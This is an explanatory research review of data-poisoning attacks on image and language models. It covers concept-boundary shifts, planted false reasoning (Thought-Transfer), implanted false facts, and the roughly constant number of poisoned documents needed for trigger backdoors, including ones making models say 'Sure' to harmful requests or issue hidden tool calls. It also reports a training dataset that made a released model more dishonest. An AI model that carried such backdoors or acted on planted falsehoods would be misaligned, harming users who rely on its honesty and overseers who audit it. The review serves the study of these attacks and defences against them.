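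LightShed needs examples to learn from, and an attacker who kept a new method private would not provide any. However, Foerster and colleagues found that one detector could recognise several existing methods. Their results are strong evidence that LightShed works against the public version of Nightshade, and weaker evidence that it would work against a private attack based on the same principle.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Nightshade's effect on a commercial image generator. Shan and colleagues tested open models they could train themselves. Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project's website, but that figure doesn't show how many altered pictures developers have collected or how many passed their filters.

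Commercial developers may also replace the original captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) points out that today's generators learn from detailed captions written by vision-language models. New captions probably wouldn't stop Nightshade, because its pictures still look like dogs to both people and ordinary classifiers. They also let an attacker alter a picture so that the captioning model describes it wrongly, and the developer's own system then creates the mislabelled pair. These attacks succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning models from Google and Microsoft, even though the attackers couldn't see inside the models. That figure measures how often the captions were wrong, not how often a commercial generator later produced the wrong image.

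## Can training text redraw a language model's concepts?

A successful Nightshade attack is easy to see because the model draws a cat when asked for a dog. A similar change in a language model is harder to detect because the model has no fixed list of categories, so researchers must first decide what counts as a concept boundary.

### Where the boundary lies in a model that writes text

Researchers can look for a concept's boundary in the model's activations. They record the activations for many texts whose category they know, then fit a linear probe, a simple classifier whose boundary is a flat surface like the one in the last layer of an image classifier. But the researchers chose this surface, and the model may not use it when it answers.

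*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a large gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model answers. One test used true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Linear probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models, which have only learned to predict text. The models' own answers were often much worse. Laubrock scored them by d′, which measures how far apart a model's ratings of true and false statements lie relative to their spread. Zero means chance, a negative value means the model tends to rate false statements as truer than true ones, and the highest possible value in this test was 4.54. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus scored −0.88. Training on example dialogues raised OLMo 2's score to 3.36 and Apertus's to 4.54. New probes fitted before and after this training would have shown no change.

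A concept's boundary can also be a pattern of answers on borderline cases. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) describes an experiment in which William Labov asked people to name drawings of cups, mugs and bowls. They agreed about typical shapes but not about intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. In another experiment, people often changed their answers about borderline cases, such as whether a tomato is a fruit, when asked again a few weeks later.

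The same test works on a language model. A researcher describes a series of vessels and records log *p*("cup") − log *p*("bowl") for each. The boundary is where this difference crosses zero. Human ratings are available for comparison. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares language models with people using two sets of ratings. The first covers how typical 552 items are of ten categories. The second covers 449 items and also includes how certain people were that each item belonged to its category.

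A looser measure is the strength of an association, such as the one between aeroplanes and speed. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) measured it as the log-probability of the expected word minus that of the model's most probable word. The score is zero when the expected word is the most probable and negative otherwise. They then tested how the score changed with context. The word "fast" should be most probable after "airplanes with strong engines are", less so after "airplanes are" or "red airplanes are", lower still after "airplanes with broken engines are", and lowest after "slow airplanes are".

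Mun and colleagues tested 199 such associations in twelve open models. The models ranked the weakening context above the contradictory one for only 10% to 24% of the associations. They ranked the irrelevant context above the weakening one about half the time, which is no better than chance. Many concepts in these models have no orderly gradient even without crafted training data, so a researcher who wants to show that a boundary has moved needs to start with a concept that has such a gradient.

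The measures can also disagree about whether a boundary exists. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the activations of all six models changed unusually sharply between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit. They did not jump near 22 °C, which the researchers took as the everyday dividing line between cold and hot, so two words can divide a scale without a matching break in the activations.

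### What a correct label means for text

An image and its label are separate, so a reviewer can compare them. When a language model learns from ordinary text, there is no separate label. For a text made of the words *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, training reduces

−Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

so each word is effectively the label for the words before it. An attacker can't make a tiny, invisible change to a word as they can to a pixel, and every false statement in a text is a wrong label in plain view.

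A reviewer who checks only the final answers can miss false reasoning, as in the Thought-Transfer attack. Even if every statement had to be true, a collection of statements could still mislead by leaving out cases that would correct the impression it gives.

Borderline cases cause a different problem because either label would pass inspection. People disagree, for example, about whether a wide cup is a bowl. An attacker could collect only such cases and label them all the same way, and no reviewer could point to a wrong label. Sometimes a correct label exists but readers can't identify it. Laubrock notes that people are close to chance at telling AI-written text from human writing, so they could not check the labels on a dataset of both by reading it.

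### Using a concept in place of a trigger word

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, came close to building text between two points in a representation. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers *z* and can turn such a list back into a sentence. To represent the concept "Asian" in restaurant reviews, they averaged the lists for the 420 training reviews containing that word and called the result δ. They then moved a positive review towards the concept:

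*z*′ = (*z* + λδ) / ‖*z* + λδ‖.

The researchers usually set λ = 2. Since *z* and δ both have length 1, this puts the new point closer to the concept than to the original review. Decoding the point gives a new sentence. For example, a review about helpful staff became "Easily the best Korean chain Asian food." Many of the new sentences used related words such as "Thai" or "Chinese" instead of "Asian". The researchers repeated the process with "waitress" as a stand-in for women.

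Chan and colleagues then labelled these positive reviews as negative and added them to the training data of three text classifiers. When the mislabelled reviews made up 1% of the training samples, the classifiers often rated positive reviews with the concept as negative, but remained accurate on ordinary reviews. The effect largely disappeared below about 0.2% for "Asian" and 0.05% for "waitress". They suggest that "waitress" needed fewer mislabelled reviews because the autoencoder had 1,522 examples to learn it from and so represented it better.

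Geometrically, these are bridging examples, since each lies between a review and the centre of a concept. But their labels are wrong. Human readers judged 98% of the "Asian" sentences and all of the "waitress" ones to be positive. Only 29% of the "Asian" and 61% of the "waitress" sentences sounded natural, compared with 96% of real reviews. The attack is also a backdoor triggered by a concept. The test reviews came from the same autoencoder as the poisoned ones, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifiers would treat reviews that people wrote about Asian restaurants.

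### Changing a chemical concept through other questions

Thought-Transfer, the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, used no trigger and targeted aromaticity, a concept with a definite scientific meaning. Aromatic molecules contain rings whose electrons are shared around the ring, which makes the molecules unusually stable. Benzene is the standard example, but many rings that contain elements besides carbon, such as nitrogen, are also aromatic. The attackers wanted a model to treat only benzene-like structures as aromatic.

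Researchers started with 1,000 questions that had worked reasoning and answers, and chose ten about organic chemistry. A separate model wrote reasoning about aromaticity that contained an error, and the researchers inserted this text into the reasoning for the ten questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on all 1,000 examples and asked it 100 new questions on the target topic.

The error appeared in 43% of the trained model's answers when a language model had blended the two pieces of reasoning, and in 34% when the attackers had joined them end to end. It never appeared in the original model's answers or in the trained model's answers on other topics. Raising the limit on the trained model's reasoning before it answered from 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) cut the error rate by 12 percentage points, but the error came back at 4,096 and above.

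Chaudhari and colleagues also used chemistry questions to teach a model a false idea about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address. They planted reasoning that a VPN gives complete anonymity, although websites can still track people through cookies and browser settings. This error appeared in 22% of the model's answers about online privacy. Product recommendations were much easier to plant with the same method, which made the model recommend a particular VPN in 69% of its answers and a fictional chemistry textbook in 79%. Chaudhari and colleagues think the concepts were harder to change because the planted errors competed with correct information from the model's earlier training.

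The attack used ten examples to change what the model wrote about a whole concept, but these are bridging examples only in a weak sense, because they connect two topics rather than lying between two categories. Their reasoning also includes the false idea explicitly. The test counted answers that contained the error, so it didn't directly measure the concept's boundary. A more direct test would present the model with a list of molecules, from benzene to less typical aromatic rings to rings that aren't aromatic, and record where its answers changed.

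### Narrow data with distant effects

A model can also change well outside the subject of its training data, even when the new behaviour is not stated anywhere in that data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, a model trained on outdated names for birds answered as though it were living in the 19th century. The old names were once in ordinary use, so this data was closer to accurate than the data in most poisoning experiments. Other datasets in the same project, including one of city names, produced effects such as a pro-Israel slant. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues describe the bird-name result as part of their motivation in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026).

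Side effects like this can occur by accident. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic found, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a business-skills dataset used in its training had made the model more dishonest. (A related effect, in which training on insecure computer code makes a model misbehave broadly, has a research literature of its own.)

Ye and colleagues automated the search to get many more examples to study. For each of eight behaviours, such as answering like someone from the 19th century or showing distress, the system produced datasets of about 150 questions and answers. In one version, a language model wrote a short description of a dataset, generated the data, trained a small model on it and measured the behaviour. It then revised the most successful descriptions and repeated the process.

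Another version rewrote the answers in existing datasets and scored each example by how much one training step on it would raise the model's preference for answers showing the behaviour over neutral ones. To a first approximation, that score is proportional to *a* · *g*, the product of gradients also used in the gradient matching attack on image classifiers. The texts didn't have to resemble the target behaviour.

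The search produced 6,575 datasets that raised the intended behaviour above its usual rate in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. An automated judge rated many of them as natural as real training data. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets had a detectable effect on all five.

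People found the dataset's effects hard to predict. After reading samples from it, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to name a behaviour it produced. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%.

The number of datasets makes the effect look stronger than it is. A dataset qualified if the behaviour rose significantly above its usual rate and appeared in at least three test responses. Ye and colleagues say the rates were often modest and some effects disappeared when they trained on the same data again. The datasets with the most surprising effects also transferred less well to other models. Of the datasets whose effect all three automated auditors failed to identify, 53% worked on all five other models, compared with 84% of those whose effect the auditors identified.

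These datasets show that examples which look harmless individually can shift a model's behaviour elsewhere. They don't show that accurate examples are enough, because the search scored data on how natural it looked, not on whether it was true. The examples are also not bridging examples. Ye and colleagues measured how often a behaviour appeared, and that frequency could rise without any change in how the model separates one concept from another.

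### How deep an implanted belief goes

A model may repeat a planted statement without using it anywhere else, and it would then be an exaggeration to say that training had redrawn its concept. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests for whether a model does more than repeat what was planted. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

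One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks is a direct question about the baking temperature, but a model that had absorbed the false fact should respond to them differently. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text based on the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

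Most of the implanted facts passed. The trained models used them in indirect tasks and usually defended them when challenged. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test on another model, Qwen3-32B. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were much less robust. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

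Similarly, ordinary probes for true and false statements, applied to the model's activations, classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller model with 20 false facts. These probes caught most of them, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Those two categories of claims were the most plausible.

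Putting the false fact in a prompt had a shallower effect, since the model often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to improve on this by training models to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of the prompt. These models held to the facts better than a model without this training, but abandoned them more easily in longer arguments than did models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

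Each of these documents takes the false claim for granted, and a reader who knew the subject could reject it, so they are not bridging examples. In the experiments, though, training implanted falsehoods more firmly when they were closer to what the model had already learned. Bridging with a series of small steps might therefore implant a claim that a single large step can't, but Slocum and colleagues implanted each fact directly and did not test this.

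### Correct labels that misled a model elsewhere

The best evidence that correctly labelled text can move other texts to the wrong side of a concept boundary comes from an experiment with no attacker. Laubrock trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 extra examples. Each extra example was a question about whether a person or an AI wrote a German news article, followed by the correct answer. The trained model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but on short chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and AI writing for human writing.

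The likely reason is that the signs of AI writing depend on the kind of text. Laubrock fitted probes to newspaper passages in several models and applied them unchanged to the chat messages, where they also separated the two classes in the wrong direction. In the training experiment, the model's answers about chats followed a probe fitted to news articles in the original base model. The model had learned a rule that worked for news and applied it to chats, where it gave wrong answers.

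Before the extra training, OLMo 2's answers on all three kinds of text had been close to chance, so the examples did not overturn a judgement that had been right. They gave a direction to one that had hardly any. Laubrock also trained versions with random labels, with labels based on how formal each article was, with an unrelated question about the same articles, and with no extra examples. The answers moved in whatever direction the labels implied, while probes on the model's activations for the texts themselves changed little. In the terms used for image classifiers, this looks more like a boundary shift than a representation shift. (In a related comparison of models before and after dialogue training, however, the change came partly from weights in the early layers, so it was not confined to the final step.)

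The news articles were not intermediate cases, and they made up about 9% of the training examples, which is a lot for a poisoning attack. But the result resembles the number-line example, where every label was correct and the error came from which examples were included.

### An experiment with graded texts

No published study appears to have added a graded series of texts between two concepts to a language model's training data and measured the boundary between those concepts before and after. The closest is a second experiment by Mun and colleagues, who trained a small model from scratch on children's stories containing two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They varied how the stories expressed these associations, then tested whether the model ranked contexts in the expected order.

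When the stories only repeated the plain statement, the model gave the feature a higher probability in a context that should strengthen it in just 3% of comparisons. That figure rose to 62% when the context in the stories explained when the feature applied. Stories made up entirely of exceptions, such as a pezzden that isn't fast, did worst overall, and Mun and colleagues conclude that these stories largely erased the default association. Atypical examples can therefore weaken a concept as the model learns it. But the model had no earlier boundary to move, and the exceptions did not lead towards a second category.

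*Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) compared representations before and after training. The researchers identified documents far from the centre of their category as likely borderline cases. Fine-tuning generally reduced the overlap between categories, and most of the remaining uncertainty was between categories that experts also consider close. However, the training data were ordinary labelled documents, with no crafted series of intermediate examples.

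A direct test could use cups and bowls. A researcher would write descriptions of vessels at steps *s* from 0, a typical cup, to 10, a typical bowl, and check with human readers where opinion divides. Suppose that the model's preference for "cup" over "bowl" before training is roughly

*L*(*s*) = *k*(*s*₀ − *s*),

where *s*₀ is the boundary and *k* measures how sharp it is. The researcher would then fine-tune the model on new texts about vessels from the disputed middle, calling each one a cup, and measure *s*₀ again on descriptions that were not in the training data.

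A change in *s*₀ would not by itself show that the concept had moved. If training made the word "cup" more likely everywhere, it would add a constant *c* to *L*, and the boundary would move by *c*/*k*. With *k* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6, it would go from 5 to 7 even though the model had learned nothing about vessels. The researcher would therefore also need questions that depend on the category without naming it, like the baking tasks of Slocum and colleagues. One could ask whether a café would serve coffee or soup in the vessel, since a mere preference for the word "cup" should not affect the answer.

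For comparison, one copy of the model would train on the same number of texts about typical cups, another on the disputed vessels with random labels, and a third on the same descriptions with an unrelated question, as in Laubrock's experiment. Fitting probes before training and refitting them afterwards would help show whether the vessels' representations had moved or only the model's answers had changed. Another version could leave the middle texts unlabelled and have the model label them, to test whether a label spreads along a chain of texts as it does along Carlini's chains of images. If the disputed vessels changed the answers about coffee and soup more than the typical cups did, the effect would come from where the examples lie and not just from how many there are.

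## How few examples are enough?

Published attacks have needed anywhere from one image to thousands of documents. Researchers report the amount as a poison count, which is the number of added examples, or as a poison fraction, which is their share of the training data. Neither predicts success on its own, because success also depends on how much ordinary data holds the boundary in place.

### A detector with an exact answer

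An anomaly detector learns what ordinary data look like and flags everything else. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a detector that keeps the mean *c* of *n* ordinary points and accepts a new point *x* if it lies within a sphere of radius *r* around that mean (‖*x* − *c*‖ ≤ *r*). The detector adds the points it accepts to its data, so an attacker can submit points that move the sphere towards an item the detector should reject.

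The attacker's best move is always to add a point at the edge of the sphere, on the line from the mean to the item. The detector accepts the point, the mean moves, and the attacker repeats the step from the new mean.

If the detector keeps all its data, the *k*th added point is one of *n* + *k*, so it moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + *k*). After *i* additions, the mean has moved by *D* radii, where

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

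Solving for *i* shows that the attacker needs at least *n*(*e*ᴰ − 1) points.

If the detector keeps only a fixed window of *n* points, each addition moves the mean by *r*/*n*, however many came before. The attacker then needs *nD* points. (This is exact if the detector makes room by removing the equivalent of one average point, and holds on average if it removes a point at random.)

Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the item lies three radii from the mean. The mean has to move two radii before the sphere reaches the item, which takes about 6,389 points if the detector keeps all its data and 2,000 if it has a fixed window. For an item six radii away, the numbers are about 147,000 and 5,000. Discarding old data lets a detector follow genuine changes, but it also means that reaching distant items takes far fewer points.

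Both formulas assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Now suppose that the detector has a fixed window and the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the new points. Each of the attacker's points moves the mean forward by *r*/*n*. Each ordinary point pulls it back, on average, by *D* times that amount, because ordinary points still centre on the original mean. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected shift never exceeds

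*D* = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the mean by only 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. To move it by two radii, the attacker would have to supply two-thirds of all new points.

This limit assumes that the attacker always knows the detector and its data, which favours the attacker. It also assumes that the ordinary data do not drift and all lie within *r* of the original mean, and that the detector keeps learning from every ordinary point, even those now outside the sphere. The last assumption is unrealistic, so Kloft and Laskov replaced it with a safeguard. If the detector starts rejecting more than a fraction α of ordinary points, the operator restores a safe version and stops the updates. The limit then becomes (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)), which is 0.063 radii when ν is 5% and α is 1%.

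Kloft and Laskov also attacked a detector trained on 250 real web requests, with the attacker supplying all the new data. The detector replaced the stored point nearest to each new one, and its mean also moved at a steady rate, about half as fast as *i*/*n*. The attacker never had to add more than about 88 requests, or 35% of the original number, before the detector accepted a real exploit, so even the hardest exploit needed a shift of only about 0.17 radii. By the formula above, an attacker who controlled only part of the traffic would need about 15% of it to move the mean that far.

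### What learning theory allows

The known results for classifiers in general concern the worst case. Blum and colleagues considered an attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled examples. They proved that if the two classes come arbitrarily close to each other, no learner of linear boundaries in two or more dimensions can guarantee that few items are attackable, however much clean data it has. If a margin separates the classes, a suitable learner can give that guarantee, but the amount of data any learner needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

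Adding examples is much safer with some other kinds of boundary. For example, the higher-dimensional version of the shortest-interval rule uses the smallest box that contains the known positives. If the positive class really is a box of this kind, adding correctly labelled examples can fix mistakes but can't create new ones.

Blum and colleagues showed that if the attacker can add at most *t* examples, a learner can keep the share of attackable items below ε with roughly *dt*/ε training examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the boundaries available to the learner can divide in every possible way. For some kinds of boundary, no learner can do better. Doubling the number of additions therefore roughly doubles the data required. With *N* training examples, the learner can withstand about ε*N*/*d* additions, a fixed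 fraction of the data.

That fraction can be tiny. A last layer that separates two classes using 2,048 features has a VC dimension of 2,049. With 50,000 training examples and ε at 1%, the formula gives about a quarter of one example. The guarantee is therefore little use for the networks that most attacks target, though this does not mean that every such network is easy to attack.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a similar rule for individual items. Suppose the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to classify an item reliably. They conjecture that no defence can then tolerate more than on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. If *N* is 50,000 and *n* is 500, the limit is on the order of 100. The intuition is that with that many poisoned examples in the dataset, any *n* examples drawn from it would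 probably include one.

Wang and colleagues proved the rule in several simple settings. In one, there are *k* kinds of object, all objects of a kind are identical, and the learner only has to learn each kind's label. It needs on the order of *k* examples to have a good chance of seeing any given kind. A training set of *N* examples has about *N*/*k* of each kind, so an attacker can make two kinds impossible to tell apart by changing on the order of *N*/*k* labels.

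The attacker in the conjecture can mislabel and remove examples as well as add them, and so has more freedom than a clean-label attacker. The conjecture is also about the best possible defence, and ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisoned examples. But in both Wang and colleagues' rule and Blum and colleagues' result, the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate grows in proportion to the training set. A fixed number should therefore become harmless as datasets grow, at least for a good enough learner.

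### About 250 documents for a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that ordinary language model training does not behave this way when the attack uses a trigger. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. In total, they trained 72 models, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data.

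Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect stayed about the same even though the fraction fell by a factor of more than 20.

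Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The formula they fitted to these results gives a success rate of (2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9ᵝ for β poisoned examples among *n*. According to this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

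Training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples for 80% success, but 90 when they cut the learning rate to one-sixteenth. In a separate experiment that resumed training a partly trained model, putting many poisoned texts in the same training step made each one less effective.

### Later tests of the constant count

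In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a trigger made models answer "Sure" to harmful requests. The threshold was again about 50 poisoned examples, across fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The threshold can be much higher for other behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that made an AI agent issue a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The fraction of poisoned examples had no consistent relationship with success. In the smallest mixture, even 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. These results support the view that the count matters more than the fraction, but the backdoor required more than ten times as many examples as the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments did.

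A low count can also fail. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor for agents in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, with either 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents added. After the usual later stages of training, the model got 32 attempts at each prompt. With either count, the backdoor appeared at least once on no more than 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% when poisoned data made up 0.1% of the training set. Each result comes from a single training run, but even 2,500 documents is ten times the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

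Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more examples and whether backdoors survive realistic later training. In their tests, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero, which suggests that later training could remove simple backdoors. The near-constant count therefore applies best to simple behaviours, when poisoned examples are spread throughout training and the attack's success is measured before any further training.

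### Why a trigger may be a special case

The number of poisoned documents needed likely stays constant because ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so none of them trains the model to continue normally after it. Adding more ordinary documents leaves the poisoned ones as the only evidence about what follows the trigger.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name "Michael". Another copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in reply to prompts without "Michael", the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained "Michael", but not when it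 contained other names.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is the sum of a weight *u* for the number task and a weight *v* for the name. The poisoned examples contain both, so they only require *u* + *v* to be high, and training tends to put the weight on the task. Clean examples contain the task without the name, which forces *u* down and therefore *v* up. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the name from the poisoned examples.

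The same effect appeared in a small image classifier. Researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. After training on these, the classifier called 9.8% of patched images of other digits a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

With bridging examples, by contrast, the target item has no special mark and shares its features with ordinary source-class examples, all correctly labelled. If *m* ordinary examples and *k* crafted ones bear on the same region of feature space, a learner that follows the majority there changes its answer only when *k* exceeds *m*. Usually, *m* grows with the dataset. Jagielski and colleagues' proof about separate groups relied on the same competition between ordinary and crafted examples. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues,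 2024) extended the proof from the smallest group to any group, with an attack that flips a number of labels proportional to the group's size.

The constant count found for triggers may therefore not hold for bridging examples. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and nobody appears to have repeated the 250-document experiment with bridging examples. However, two of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments on frozen features allow a smaller test. In one, they varied the number of crafted images in a training set of 2,500. In the other, they varied the size of the training set and kept the poison fraction at 1%. Together, the experiments show how often the attack succeeded with the same number of crafted images in training sets of different sizes.

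| Crafted images | Training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

For both attacks, the same number of crafted images worked less well in a larger dataset. The comparison at 250 crafted images exaggerates the difference, because they would fill the whole destination class in the smaller dataset, where each class had only 250 images. But with 100 crafted images, quadrupling the data still cut the success of feature collision from 59% to 23%. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a hundred times as much data had hardly any effect.

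The poison fraction is not a reliable guide either. Schwarzschild and colleagues also recreated each attack's original conditions and kept the fraction at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. Convex Polytope's may have fallen because the attack has to adjust all its crafted images together, which becomes harder when there are hundreds of them.

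The inference may also fail when few ordinary examples lie near the target item. Little then offsets the effect of a bridging example, so the number needed may stay low even in a large dataset. On the number line, one example in the gap was enough, and a thousand examples elsewhere made no difference. Outliers and rare subjects are the most likely to stay in such gaps as a dataset grows.

### Do the Nightshade counts fit?

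Nightshade is a useful comparison because it has no trigger. Its altered pictures for "dog" have to compete with the ordinary pictures of dogs in the same round of training, and the number needed was about 2% of that clean data. At that rate, a concept with 5,000 clean pictures would need about 100 altered ones, and a concept with 50,000 would need about 1,000. Competition from clean data would produce this proportional increase.

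By contrast, hundreds of times as much clean data hardly protected the larger public models that Shan and colleagues tested. But those models had been trained on most of that data before the attack began, and old examples can lose influence once training on them stops, much as they do in Kloft and Laskov's detector when they leave its window.

The Nightshade counts are therefore consistent with the inference but do not prove it. A stronger test would mix the same number of altered pictures into full training runs of different sizes, as Souly and colleagues did with documents.

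Souly and colleagues found another hint that competing examples matter more than clean examples in general. After giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor, they trained it on German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably, even though the model had learned it from a dataset with more than 9,800 clean examples. The comparison is imperfect because the competing examples came after the poisoned ones instead of being mixed with them.

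General damage to a language model is another effect that needs no trigger and depends on the fraction of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different fractions of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly *C*εᵃ, where ε is the poison fraction and *C* and *a* are constants that depend on the model and the stage of training. Under this rule, a fixed number of corrupted documents does less damage as the clean data grow. If *a* were 1, 20 times as much clean data would cut the damage to about a twentieth. However, Halder and colleagues studied overall quality, and a bridging attack can move one item without affecting overall quality much.

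### Does model size matter?

Larger models learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison, but they also usually train on more data, which could protect them. Souly and colleagues increased model size and training data together in their main experiment, and the number of poisoned examples needed stayed about the same. They point out that if the extra clean data offered even slight protection, greater vulnerability in the larger models must have offset it.

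Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of model size without a trigger. In 1,626 experiments, they flipped the labels of a group of similar training examples and measured how far accuracy on that group fell. With two flipped labels for every correct one, the largest models lost 89% more accuracy than the smallest on census records, 45% more on online comments and 22% more on photographs of faces. With equal numbers of flipped and correct labels, there was no difference between the largest and smallest models on faces.

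The differences between models were largest for medium-sized groups. One contained 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists. The attack reduced accuracy on this group by 2 percentage points in BERT Tiny, the smallest language model, and by 82 points in the larger BERT Medium. Gupta and colleagues think that larger models can memorise a group separately, while smaller ones have to treat it like similar comments.

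The smallest groups resisted the attack in models of every size, possibly because they received few flipped labels. Gupta and colleagues kept the ratio of flipped to correct labels fixed, so groups with less competing data also had fewer flipped labels. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that less competing data makes an attack easier. An attack may need some minimum number of examples before the model learns a general rule from them, as trigger attacks did. It also needs enough examples to outweigh the competing data.

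Halder and colleagues also found that larger models were more sensitive to corrupted text. None of these studies measured how model size affects the number of correctly labelled bridging examples needed. Gupta and colleagues used wrong labels, and their largest language model was far smaller than the models companies deploy today.

### Comparing the main experiments

The percentage of a dataset that is poisoned can make an attack look smaller than it is, because most of the dataset may have little to do with the target. Geiping and colleagues poisoned only 0.05% of ImageNet, but that is about 640 images, or about half the size of one of its 1,000 classes. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, or a tenth of one class.

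An attacker may struggle to place that many examples. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled one such website would supply only a small share of a class's images, but could also set up several sites.

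The success rates below measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. Fractions are of the whole training set unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Experiment | Goal | Training | Poison count | Poison fraction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Misclassify one photograph | Last layer only | 1 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope | Misclassify one photograph | Last layer only | 25 | 1% | 85% on a known network, 8.5% on other designs |
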